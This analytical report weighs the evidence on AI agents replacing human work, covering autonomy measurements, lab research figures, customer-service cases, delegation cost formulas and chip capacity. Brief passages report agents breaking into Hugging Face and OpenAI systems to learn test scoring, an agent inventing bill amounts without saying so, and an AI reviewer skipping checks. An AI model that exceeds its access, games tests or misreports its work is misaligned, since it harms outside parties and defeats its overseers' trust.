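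None of these measures covers what happens to the work after the session ends. If an agent reconciles the bank account but overlooks the missing electricity bill, the log will probably show the delegated work as successful. The log also does not show whether, without the agent, a colleague would have done the work or no one would have.

### How long agents run before someone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest runs, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

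Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that the longest runs lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust contributed. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that this is not directly comparable with the length of runs. An agent that did five hours of human work in 40 minutes would be consistent with both figures. METR's tasks also have no real consequences, whereas an employer may have good reason to stop an agent that would probably have succeeded.

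People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for problems, which is closer to how a manager supervises a trained employee.

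Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where Claude stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. An employer could prevent the access problems by granting more access. Offering a choice may be what one would want from a good employee, though the study cannot show whether Claude asked at the right moments. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or to correct something.

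Even in long sessions, people and agents do different parts of the work. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic used a classifier to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) provides more recent figures on users of its coding agent, Codex. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), about 81% of individual users had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than half an hour, and about 26% had delegated something that would take more than eight hours. These are a model's estimates for a small sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They show that many people have tried to hand over a day's work, but not how often they do so or how often the results are usable.

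Most of this evidence concerns programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample also overweights work done in many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file.

### Research tasks at the AI laboratories

The AI laboratories are probably the most advanced users of agents. In an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic wrote that they had privileged early access to the newest tools, but that their experience might still show what is coming elsewhere. The laboratories also sell these tools, which is a reason to look closely at how they produce their figures.

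OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, describes how the company measures success. An AI agent judges whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out sessions where the outcome is uncertain. This could raise the reported success rate if researchers tend to abandon failed work without saying so. The report also shows that, over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

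Success depends on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for *inference*, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A change in which tasks researchers delegate can therefore look like a change in the agents' ability. If a laboratory delegated only these two kinds of task, increasing monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to half would raise the success rate from 36% to 52%, even if the agents hadn't improved. Monitoring was one of the kinds of agent work that grew most at OpenAI between January and August, which may explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. Employers still benefit when researchers learn which tasks to delegate, even though that isn't progress in AI.

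OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day suggests that the system still needs much more attention than a trained employee.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. To "lead" a task means to complete most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, much like level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, so this work still requires human attention. The Rundown AI explains that the estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's ratings of its own contribution. This is a weakness, since the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was far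 too lenient.

Both companies also count the hours that agents run. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in mid-August, and each researcher's agents averaged 5.7 such days of running time in October. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August, even when only interactive agents are counted. But the value of an hour of agent time varies, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that it is unclear whether the extra machine hours bring equally large gains in research. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power.

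There is better evidence of replacement in one small part of the work, troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined. Agents have replaced this task but not the colleagues who did it, who now have time for other work, such as improving the systems.

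In a survey of 101 researchers at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and it doesn't mean agents could do 40% of the team's jobs, since the remaining people would be directing them. Those interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so such ideas may not keep coming only from people.

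### Why code written is not work replaced

Anthropic said in its October 2026 securities filing, as reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If people wrote 10% of that, they were each writing four and a half times as much as in 2024, so the 90% figure doesn't mean Claude had taken over 90% of the programmers' work. At that level of output, Claude's share would have to exceed about 98% before people wrote less code than in 2024.

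In practice, the engineers probably write much less code by hand, because they now spend more time directing and reviewing. But the calculation shows that we cannot infer from a share of the code how much human work has disappeared. Much of the new code might never have existed if writing it had still taken as much work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that extra code on GitHub brought few extra releases.

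A Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives some evidence that the extra code is sound. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits each as in December 2025, and their colleagues deleted or undid agents' code no more often than people's. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters' code output rose greatly. Engineers were not randomly assigned to the groups, so the adopters may have been about to write more code anyway.

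The remaining work is largely supervision. Employees spend 22% of their time managing agents, or about nine hours of a 40-hour week, up from 10% a year earlier. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees therefore build tools that show them what the agents are doing, and must leave some of the output unread. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

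Junior staff have meanwhile fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of its existing technical staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report, because the company was about to sell stock to the public. Anthropic would still employ more junior technical staff than before if its technical staff as a whole grew by more than half.

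Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the interviewees, layoffs were rare but companies were hiring fewer people, and AI often paid off most where a firm had redesigned jobs around it. These companies are all Anthropic's customers, so they don't represent employers in general, but the interviews suggest that replacement would first show up in hiring. A firm can replace a worker without dismissing anyone by never advertising a post, and logs of its agents' sessions would not show this.

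### Klarna and Salesforce

Customer service is the clearest case of agents taking over work from people. Questions arrive one at a time, many are alike, and the software can pass difficult ones to a person. The March edition of the Economic Index reports that automated help with payments and billing is common in Claude's API traffic and needs much less human involvement per exchange than chat does.

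Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two thirds of the company's customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and were about as satisfied as with human staff. Outside contractors employed most of the people who had done this work, so Klarna could use fewer of them without dismissing its own employees.

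In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring customer service staff again, on flexible terms and working from home, so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept its AI assistant and gave it more to do, though many reports presented the hiring as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

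"The work of 853 people" is calculated from the volume of conversations and is not a count of jobs. The assistant probably gets the easier questions, leaving people with the ones that take longer. But because software handles most of the conversations, Klarna clearly needs fewer people than it otherwise would. It reversed only its attempt to provide as little human service as possible.

Salesforce sells software for managing customers. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because its Agentforce agents were handling about half of customers' conversations. Weeks earlier, he had insisted that AI would not cause mass layoffs among office workers. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff into other roles, such as sales.

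Salesforce became more cautious about the technology, though it did not announce that it would rebuild the support team. In December 2025 The Information reported that executives had less confidence in language models than a year before, and that Agentforce was relying more on fixed rules for steps that must happen every time. One customer, the home security company Vivint, found that its agents sometimes failed to send a satisfaction survey despite instructions to do so. A fixed trigger solved the problem, much as fixed procedures had helped Anthropic's shop.

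These two companies' accounts are better evidence of replacement than the share of code AI writes at the laboratories, because they describe work that fewer people now do. But both companies promote their success with AI to customers or investors, and neither has published an independent comparison of service before and after. Their experience is also weak evidence about accountants, whose responsibilities last for months, while most customer service conversations end within minutes.

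### Limits on what agents may do

Employers can also limit what a capable agent does because they do not trust it with access. In Anthropic's February study of autonomy, 80% of agents' actions through the API came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way. About 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

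Employers got a further reason for caution in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI then restricted its agents. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service in which models train, then restored it with much tighter limits. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in August it confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research systems because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the computing power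 this freed.

These restrictions applied to the training of new models, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary offices. But they show that an employer may give a more capable agent less freedom because it could do more damage. A company might reasonably let a bookkeeping agent read its bank account but require an accountant to release every payment, however well the agent reconciles the books.

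## The cost of an agent and of a person for the same work

An agent's token bill for a task can be less than a hundredth of a person's wage for it. Much of that saving disappears once the employer counts checking, failed work and the mistakes that nobody catches. For example, if a company makes an accountant release every payment its bookkeeping agent prepares, her time is part of the agent's cost.

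### When delegating pays

Suppose an employer gives a task to an agent first, and a person redoes it if the result is not good enough. Let c be the cost of the agent's run, r the review cost, p the chance that the result is acceptable, and H the cost of having a person do the task. The employer always pays c and r, and also pays H whenever the agent fails, so the average cost is

c + r + (1 − p)H

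Without the agent, the task costs H. Delegating is therefore cheaper when

c + r < pH

A bank reconciliation that takes an accountant three hours at €40 an hour costs €120 (H). If the agent's run costs €2 and checking its work takes an hour, or another €40, the agent has to succeed more than 35% of the time to save money.

The cost of review can also include the time an expert spends waiting for the AI's output. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value of AI's work with the energy it uses, counts this time.

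The employer could also run the agent again after a failure. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an acceptable result would cost (c + r)/p on average, which is below H under the same condition. But METR found that GPT-5 always failed at some tasks near its time horizon, and retrying those tasks only adds to the cost.

People's work often needs checking too. If it needs the same check, the condition becomes c + r < p(H + r), which is easier to meet. As p approaches 1, this becomes c < H, so for a true virtual worker the comparison would be between the cost of tokens and the cost of wages.

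### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a good dataset for trying the formula because clients had paid for the projects. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety capped spending per project at $150 for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap per project | $150 | $50 |
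| Projects completed to the client's standard | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Expected saving (pH) | $95 | $50 |
| Left to pay for review if the run costs the full cap | −$55 | about $0 |
| Left to pay for review if the run costs half the cap | $20 | $25 |

If each run cost the full cap, using Fable 5 would lose money even without any review, and using Opus 4.8 would break even only without review. Actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the caps high enough for most runs to finish without reaching them. If runs cost half the cap, a client whose time is worth $60 an hour could spend 20 to 25 minutes reviewing each project and still break even. The judges took only 11 minutes, but they did not have to explain the project to the agent or rely on the result.

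The estimate of the expected saving could also be too high, since agents may succeed mainly at cheap projects. The six projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth $287 on average, about half the overall average. If the projects Fable 5 completes were also worth about half the average, its expected saving would be about $45 instead of $95.

But a client can raise p by choosing suitable projects. With a $150 run and $50 of review, the agent needs to succeed a third of the time. That may be realistic if the client delegates only work that agents already do fairly well, such as logos and written reports. An agent can also fail more often on expensive projects and still save the client money. At a 15.8% chance of success, the expected saving on a $2,000 project is $316, more than twice Fable 5's cap.

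### Cheap runs and expensive checks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The open-source agent OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90% less).

But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures were hard to see. One agent could not read the amounts on scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. To catch that, a reviewer would have to compare every entry with its bill, which is most of the original job. If checking cost $10 a task, the $2.39 agent would have to succeed half the time to break even with a person. For their fee, the freelancers also provided extras nobody had asked for. Two out of three made web pages that worked on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while the agents' pages suited only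 laptops.

A little human help can be more worthwhile than a full check afterwards. The Manus agent failed one data analysis because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly and 69% faster than a person working alone. This is only one task, but it shows that a small review cost can raise p a great deal.

OpenAI's researchers made the full calculation for 220 office tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They put the average cost of an expert's work at $361, using the median wage in each occupation. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. They counted a result as acceptable only if experts preferred it to the professional's, and assumed that a person would otherwise do the task from scratch. The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than the expert. A number below 1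 means the model cost more.

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Cost of the run alone | One try, then a person | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times cheaper | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times cheaper | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times cheaper | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times cheaper | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o is by far the cheapest model to run, but the only one that loses money. It succeeds 12.5% of the time, which saves $45 on average, while the review costs $86. A GPT-5 run costs about 76 cents out of an average total of $307, so free tokens would barely lower the total. GPT-5 produces its result 90 times faster than the expert, but the whole process, with one try and a review, is only 1.12 times faster.

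An employer can therefore save money by paying more for each run, if those runs succeed more often. With GDPval's costs, the total per task is $340 for a $1 run that succeeds 30% of the time and $250 for a $20 run that succeeds 60% of the time. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on agents' costs, likewise concludes that a cheaper run can raise total spending if it causes more rework. OpenAI gives finance chiefs the same advice in *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026). The company has an interest in selling its more expensive models, but the calculation above supports its advice.

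Patwardhan and colleagues probably underestimate the saving, because much of the GPT-5 work that was judged worse than the expert's was still usable. When other experts rated that work, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". That would make at most 18% of all GPT-5's work unusable. If people redid only that part, the total cost would fall to about $151, and the expert would cost 2.4 times as much as using GPT-5.

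In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on the time AI saves, independent researcher Lijo (2026) calculates that GPT-5 would make the process 3.56 times faster, instead of 1.12 times, if failed work took no time to fix. Better answers from the model could not raise the 3.56 limit, because the review alone takes 27% of the expert's time.

Newer models have brought the cost per task closer to the cost of review alone. GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional 74% of the time in February. At the same review cost, and ignoring the price of running the model, using it would cost about $180 per task, half as much as the expert. Even a perfect model would cost $86 per task in review, so an employer could get below that only by checking the work faster or checking less of it.

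Researchers have begun to include this human effort when they judge agents. Xu and colleagues discuss it in terms of "agentic ROI", the return on investment from using an agent, and argue that research should count both the human and computing resources the work requires. An employer can safely check less of an agent's work only if the agent is dependable, and *READY or Not* points out that current tests leave a gap in measuring dependability.

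### Longer tasks

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord, who also proposed the half-life model of agents' reliability, asks whether agents get more expensive as they take on longer tasks. He defines an agent's *hourly cost* as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours the task takes a person. Claude Opus 4.1 had a two-hour horizon, so its hourly cost is the cost of a run on a two-hour task divided by two.

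The hourly costs of the models here are read from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with its budget. A human software engineer costs $120 an hour whatever the length of the task. At their most economical points, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. But each extra dollar extends a model's horizon by less, so the hourly cost rises on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

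An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so replacing an engineer who costs $120 an hour saves money only if the agent costs less than $60 an hour, before any review. If GPT-5 also cost $120 an hour, it would cost $240 on a two-hour task and save an average of $120 in engineer time.

Ord warns that the chart's prices for OpenAI models were estimated from the older o1 and could be several times too high. His method probably also overstates costs. METR's horizon depends partly on successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and those tasks need the largest budgets. Dividing such a budget by the shorter horizon makes a typical run look more expensive than it is. The figures are therefore weak evidence that agents cost nearly as much as people, but they do suggest that the longest tasks a model can do may cost far more per hour than easier ones.

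Even if an agent's hourly cost stays constant, longer tasks become more expensive because more attempts fail. The post *Agent economics* applies Ord's half-life model to costs. In that model, an agent with a one-hour horizon needs an average of two attempts to complete a one-hour task, four for a two-hour task and 16 for a four-hour task.

If the employer keeps trying until the agent succeeds, the longest task worth delegating takes a person

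t = h × log₂(w/(k + v))

where h is the 50% horizon, w the person's hourly wage, and k and v the costs of the run and the review for each hour of human work in the task. Take a horizon of 16 hours, a wage of $120, a run cost of $12 and a review cost of $30. The limit is then about 24 hours. Free tokens would raise it only to 32 hours, while doubling the horizon would raise it to 48.

This supports the post's claim that the half-life matters much more than any other input. *On economics of A(S)I agents* similarly argues that the main cost of complex tasks is human checking rather than computing. It adds that costs rise less steeply if an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Checkpoints, as in Demirer and colleagues' model, also keep a late failure from wasting all the earlier work.

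### Mistakes that reach the customer

All these calculations assume that the reviewer catches every failure. Lijo describes two hypothetical analysts who use AI to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, which takes 90 minutes by hand. The first compares the draft with the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and accepts it after six minutes. The second analyst spends less time but leaves the two mistakes for somebody else to deal with.

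Let e be the extra chance, compared with a person's work, that a mistake gets through, and let L be what it costs. Delegating then pays only when

c + r + eL < pH

Lijo applies this reasoning to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more mistakes per hundred answers, so the AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes.

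Reviewers can also spend too long checking an agent's work, and Lijo uses a simple model to find the best review time. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if it reaches the customer. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of the agent's drafts contain a mistake. At an error rate of 30%, the reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on each draft. At 3%, six minutes is enough. In both cases 0.85% of drafts still go out with a mistake, because the reviewer spends less time checking a better agent's drafts. In this model, a better agent makes the work cheaper but no more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

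People who trust an agent too much check its work too little, and AI reviewers can do the same. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review draft briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. No errors got through when the instructions gave the true error rate, but when they gave it as 3%, the model skipped checking 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the instructions, skipping these checks saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage. In another part of the experiment, having Sonnet review a cheaper model's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet do the work itself, and neither method let any errors through. The experiment was small and used one reviewer model, so its exact numbers matter less than the warning that automatic reviewers can check too little.

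Rare mistakes can wipe out the savings from using an agent. When graders on GDPval preferred a human expert's work to GPT-5's, they rated GPT-5's work "catastrophic" about 3% of the time, meaning that it might, for example, insult a customer or recommend fraud. That is at most about one in 55 of all its results. An employer who skipped review would save $360 per task, so one mistake costing $20,000 would cancel the savings from about 55 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out such mistakes.

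Liability determines who pays L. An outside accountant's fee includes the cost of her insurance, and a client can usually claim against her for a serious mistake. Software contracts commonly limit what the provider owes, so the employer bears most of the loss from an agent's mistake. An accountant who signs off an agent's work may also want more time to check it, because she will share the blame for the agent's mistakes.

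### Paying per result

Providers could take on some of the risk by charging only for successful work. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief Friar (2026) expects this "outcome-based pricing" to emerge as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery and financial modelling.

If each run costs c and has a probability p of being accepted, a provider has to charge at least c/p per accepted result to cover its failed runs. The employer also spends r reviewing each attempt, so it can pay the provider at most H − r/p before the total exceeds H, the cost of having a person do the work. For GPT-5 on the GDPval tasks, any price between about $2 and $140 would meet both conditions. For Fable 5 on the freelance projects, a provider whose runs all reached the cap would have to charge about $950 for work that a freelancer sells for $600.

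Paying per result is simplest when success is easy to verify. In customer service, a company might pay for each problem its agent solves, but a customer who gives up can look much like one whose problem was solved. The employer also bears the cost of hidden mistakes unless the contract provides otherwise.

### Set-up costs

Before an agent does any work, somebody has to connect it to the company's systems, decide what it may access and write its instructions. If this costs F and the agent does N tasks, each task has to save an average of F/N, after running costs, to recover the money. An agent that succeeds at the €120 reconciliation 80% of the time and still needs an hour of checking would save €54 a month. A small manufacturer that pays €3,000 for set-up would need more than four and a half years to recover it. An accounting firm that could use the same set-up for 200 clients would recover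 it in the first month.

Set-up costs held back automation before agents existed. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks that computer vision (software that interprets images) could do. The study estimated that American businesses would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of this work, measured by the wages paid for it. Acemoglu used this figure in his forecast. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

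Companies usually had to collect and label images to train such a system for each task. A general model can now do many tasks from written instructions, so much of that initial expense is gone for computer work. Runs have also become cheaper. Mertens and Thompson (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of performance on AI tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

The study's main lesson, that work AI can do may not be worth handing over, still applies, though much of the cost now recurs with each task. A large company could spread the price of a vision system over thousands of sites, but if a reconciliation takes an hour to check, the company pays for that hour every time.

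Employers need evidence that an agent is reliable before they stop checking its work, and small employers produce little of it. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 0.85%. An employer would need to see 352 drafts in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was that low. A company that closes its books once a month would need 29 years. A provider that could pool results from thousands of similar companies might need only days, though each company would still have to decide whether its own books were similar enough to the others.

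### Why AI bills can exceed salaries

Some companies already spend more on AI than on the people who use it. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and that the 90th percentile was above $7,000. In November it reported a median of $2,400 a day, which would be $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. Coding-agent use at OpenAI has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI.

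Bryan Catanzaro, who leads an AI research team at the chip company Nvidia, made a similar comparison in June. A headline on Fortune's *Automation* page quotes him as saying, "The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee." Because his team does research, its computing costs may include training experiments as well as agents.

ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* describes token costs as a recurring problem for businesses over the past year, partly because providers increasingly charge by use. It cites the research firm Gartner's projection that these costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028.

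These bills can be high even when each run is cheap, because people start so many runs. Suppose a run costs $60 and does work that would take a person three hours at $100 an hour. The run costs a fifth of the $300 the person would. A researcher who starts 40 of these runs in a day spends $2,400, which could easily be more than her own pay for that day, even though hiring people to do the same work would cost $12,000.

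Use has grown enough to make this plausible. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase for staff in legal roles was 13-fold. More than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

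The spending is worthwhile only if the results are worth more than the runs cost. OpenAI would probably never have hired people to do all 40 pieces of work, so their human cost, H, overstates what it gains. If the 40 runs produced only $1,500 of useful research, they would lose money, although each was far cheaper than a person. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that spending grows because better models make more work worth doing. This is reasonable, but bills would also grow if people ran agents carelessly because each run seemed cheap. ITPro mentions "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using as many tokens as possible, as one cause of rising costs.

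List prices also overstate what OpenAI pays for its own researchers' agents, since it runs the models itself. Those agents still have a cost, because they use chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model.

These bills are a poor guide to what an agent would cost in most accounting departments, where the amount of work is largely fixed. AI researchers can nearly always think of another experiment to run, but a manufacturer closes its books twelve times a year however cheap the agent is.

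## Falling prices and the number of agents that chips can run

A manufacturer that closes its books every month will pay less to run an agent for each close as AI gets cheaper, while its accountant's salary will probably rise. The agent should therefore become cheaper relative to the accountant, provided there are enough chips to run all the agents that employers want.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

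In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how fast a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, at different dates since 2023. On average, that price fell 47% a quarter, which compounds to a fall of about 13-fold a year.

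In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about $0.30 a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, roughly 725 times less. The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors match it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) also attributes part of the fall in prices to competition, and the rest to better chips and more efficient algorithms.

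Cheaper tokens change the comparison with wages much more for some work than for others. On GDPval's office tasks, a 13-fold fall in the price of a GPT-5 run would save only 70 cents of a $307 total. But a Fable 5 run on a freelance project could cost as much as $150, more than the $95 it saved on average. If the price of the same performance fell 13-fold, the run would cost about $11.50, and the client could spend over an hour on review and still save money. Epoch's five tests contain nothing like a freelance project, though, so the price of such work may fall more slowly.

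*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower decline, using an index of more than 21,000 list prices adjusted for the models' capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% confidence interval 10 to 59%), but did not fall in the last six months. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task. This does not contradict Epoch's result, because Zhu had token counts from only one date and for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices.

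Epoch tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu's index covers everything on sale. An employer that keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model might see its prices fall at something like Epoch's rate. One that stays with the same model saves very little, because a given model's list price falls by only about 7% a year.

### Why spending per task can still rise

Many buyers want the new model rather than last year's performance at a lower price. The new model usually costs about as much per token as the one it replaces, or more. The average list price in Zhu's data rose by about 7% a year.

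Newer models also use more tokens. Ben Cottier explains in his FAR.AI talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that reasoning models get better results the more reasoning tokens they generate. The best available result can therefore become more expensive even while every earlier result gets cheaper.

Agents add to this by rereading. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the text the agents read was text they had already processed. If each step of a task adds 500 tokens to the record and the agent rereads the whole record every time, then over 200 steps it takes in 100,000 new tokens but processes about 10 million. Providers charge less for text they have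 stored from an earlier step, but even at a tenth of the normal price, the rereading would cost about ten times as much as the new text. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the cost of rereading.

### From memory chips to agents

Epoch researcher Jason Li estimated how many agents the world's chips could run at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the calculation, which starts with *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory beside an AI processor. Its supply limits how many processors manufacturers can make. Li projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many Nvidia GB300 processors they would be enough for. Each GB300 has about 288 gigabytes, so a billion gigabytes is enough for about 3.5 million processors.

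Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of tokens a processor can produce each second, using the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 as an example. The processor first reads the agent's context, which mainly takes computation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's weights and the agent's stored context from memory for each token. Fetching the weights takes the same time for one agent as for hundreds, so serving many agents together costs much less per agent, until computation becomes the limit.

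In theory, a rack of 72 GB200 processors could generate more than 600,000 tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens. Tests on real hardware brought the estimate down to 400,000. The table extends the results to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 processors Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The number of agents is the total tokens per second divided by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch thinks users would accept.

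| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Agents at once | Agents per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

An agent with a long record of earlier steps takes up as much hardware as 40 agents that answer short requests, so estimates of how many agents chips can run depend heavily on what the agents are doing.

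Li's October estimate uses newer models and counts all the processors that could be built with the memory shipped through 2027. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, it relies on benchmarks of how many agents the hardware can serve. Artificial Analysis runs a test of this kind, which replays recorded coding sessions on a system to find the most agents it can run at once without any becoming too slow.

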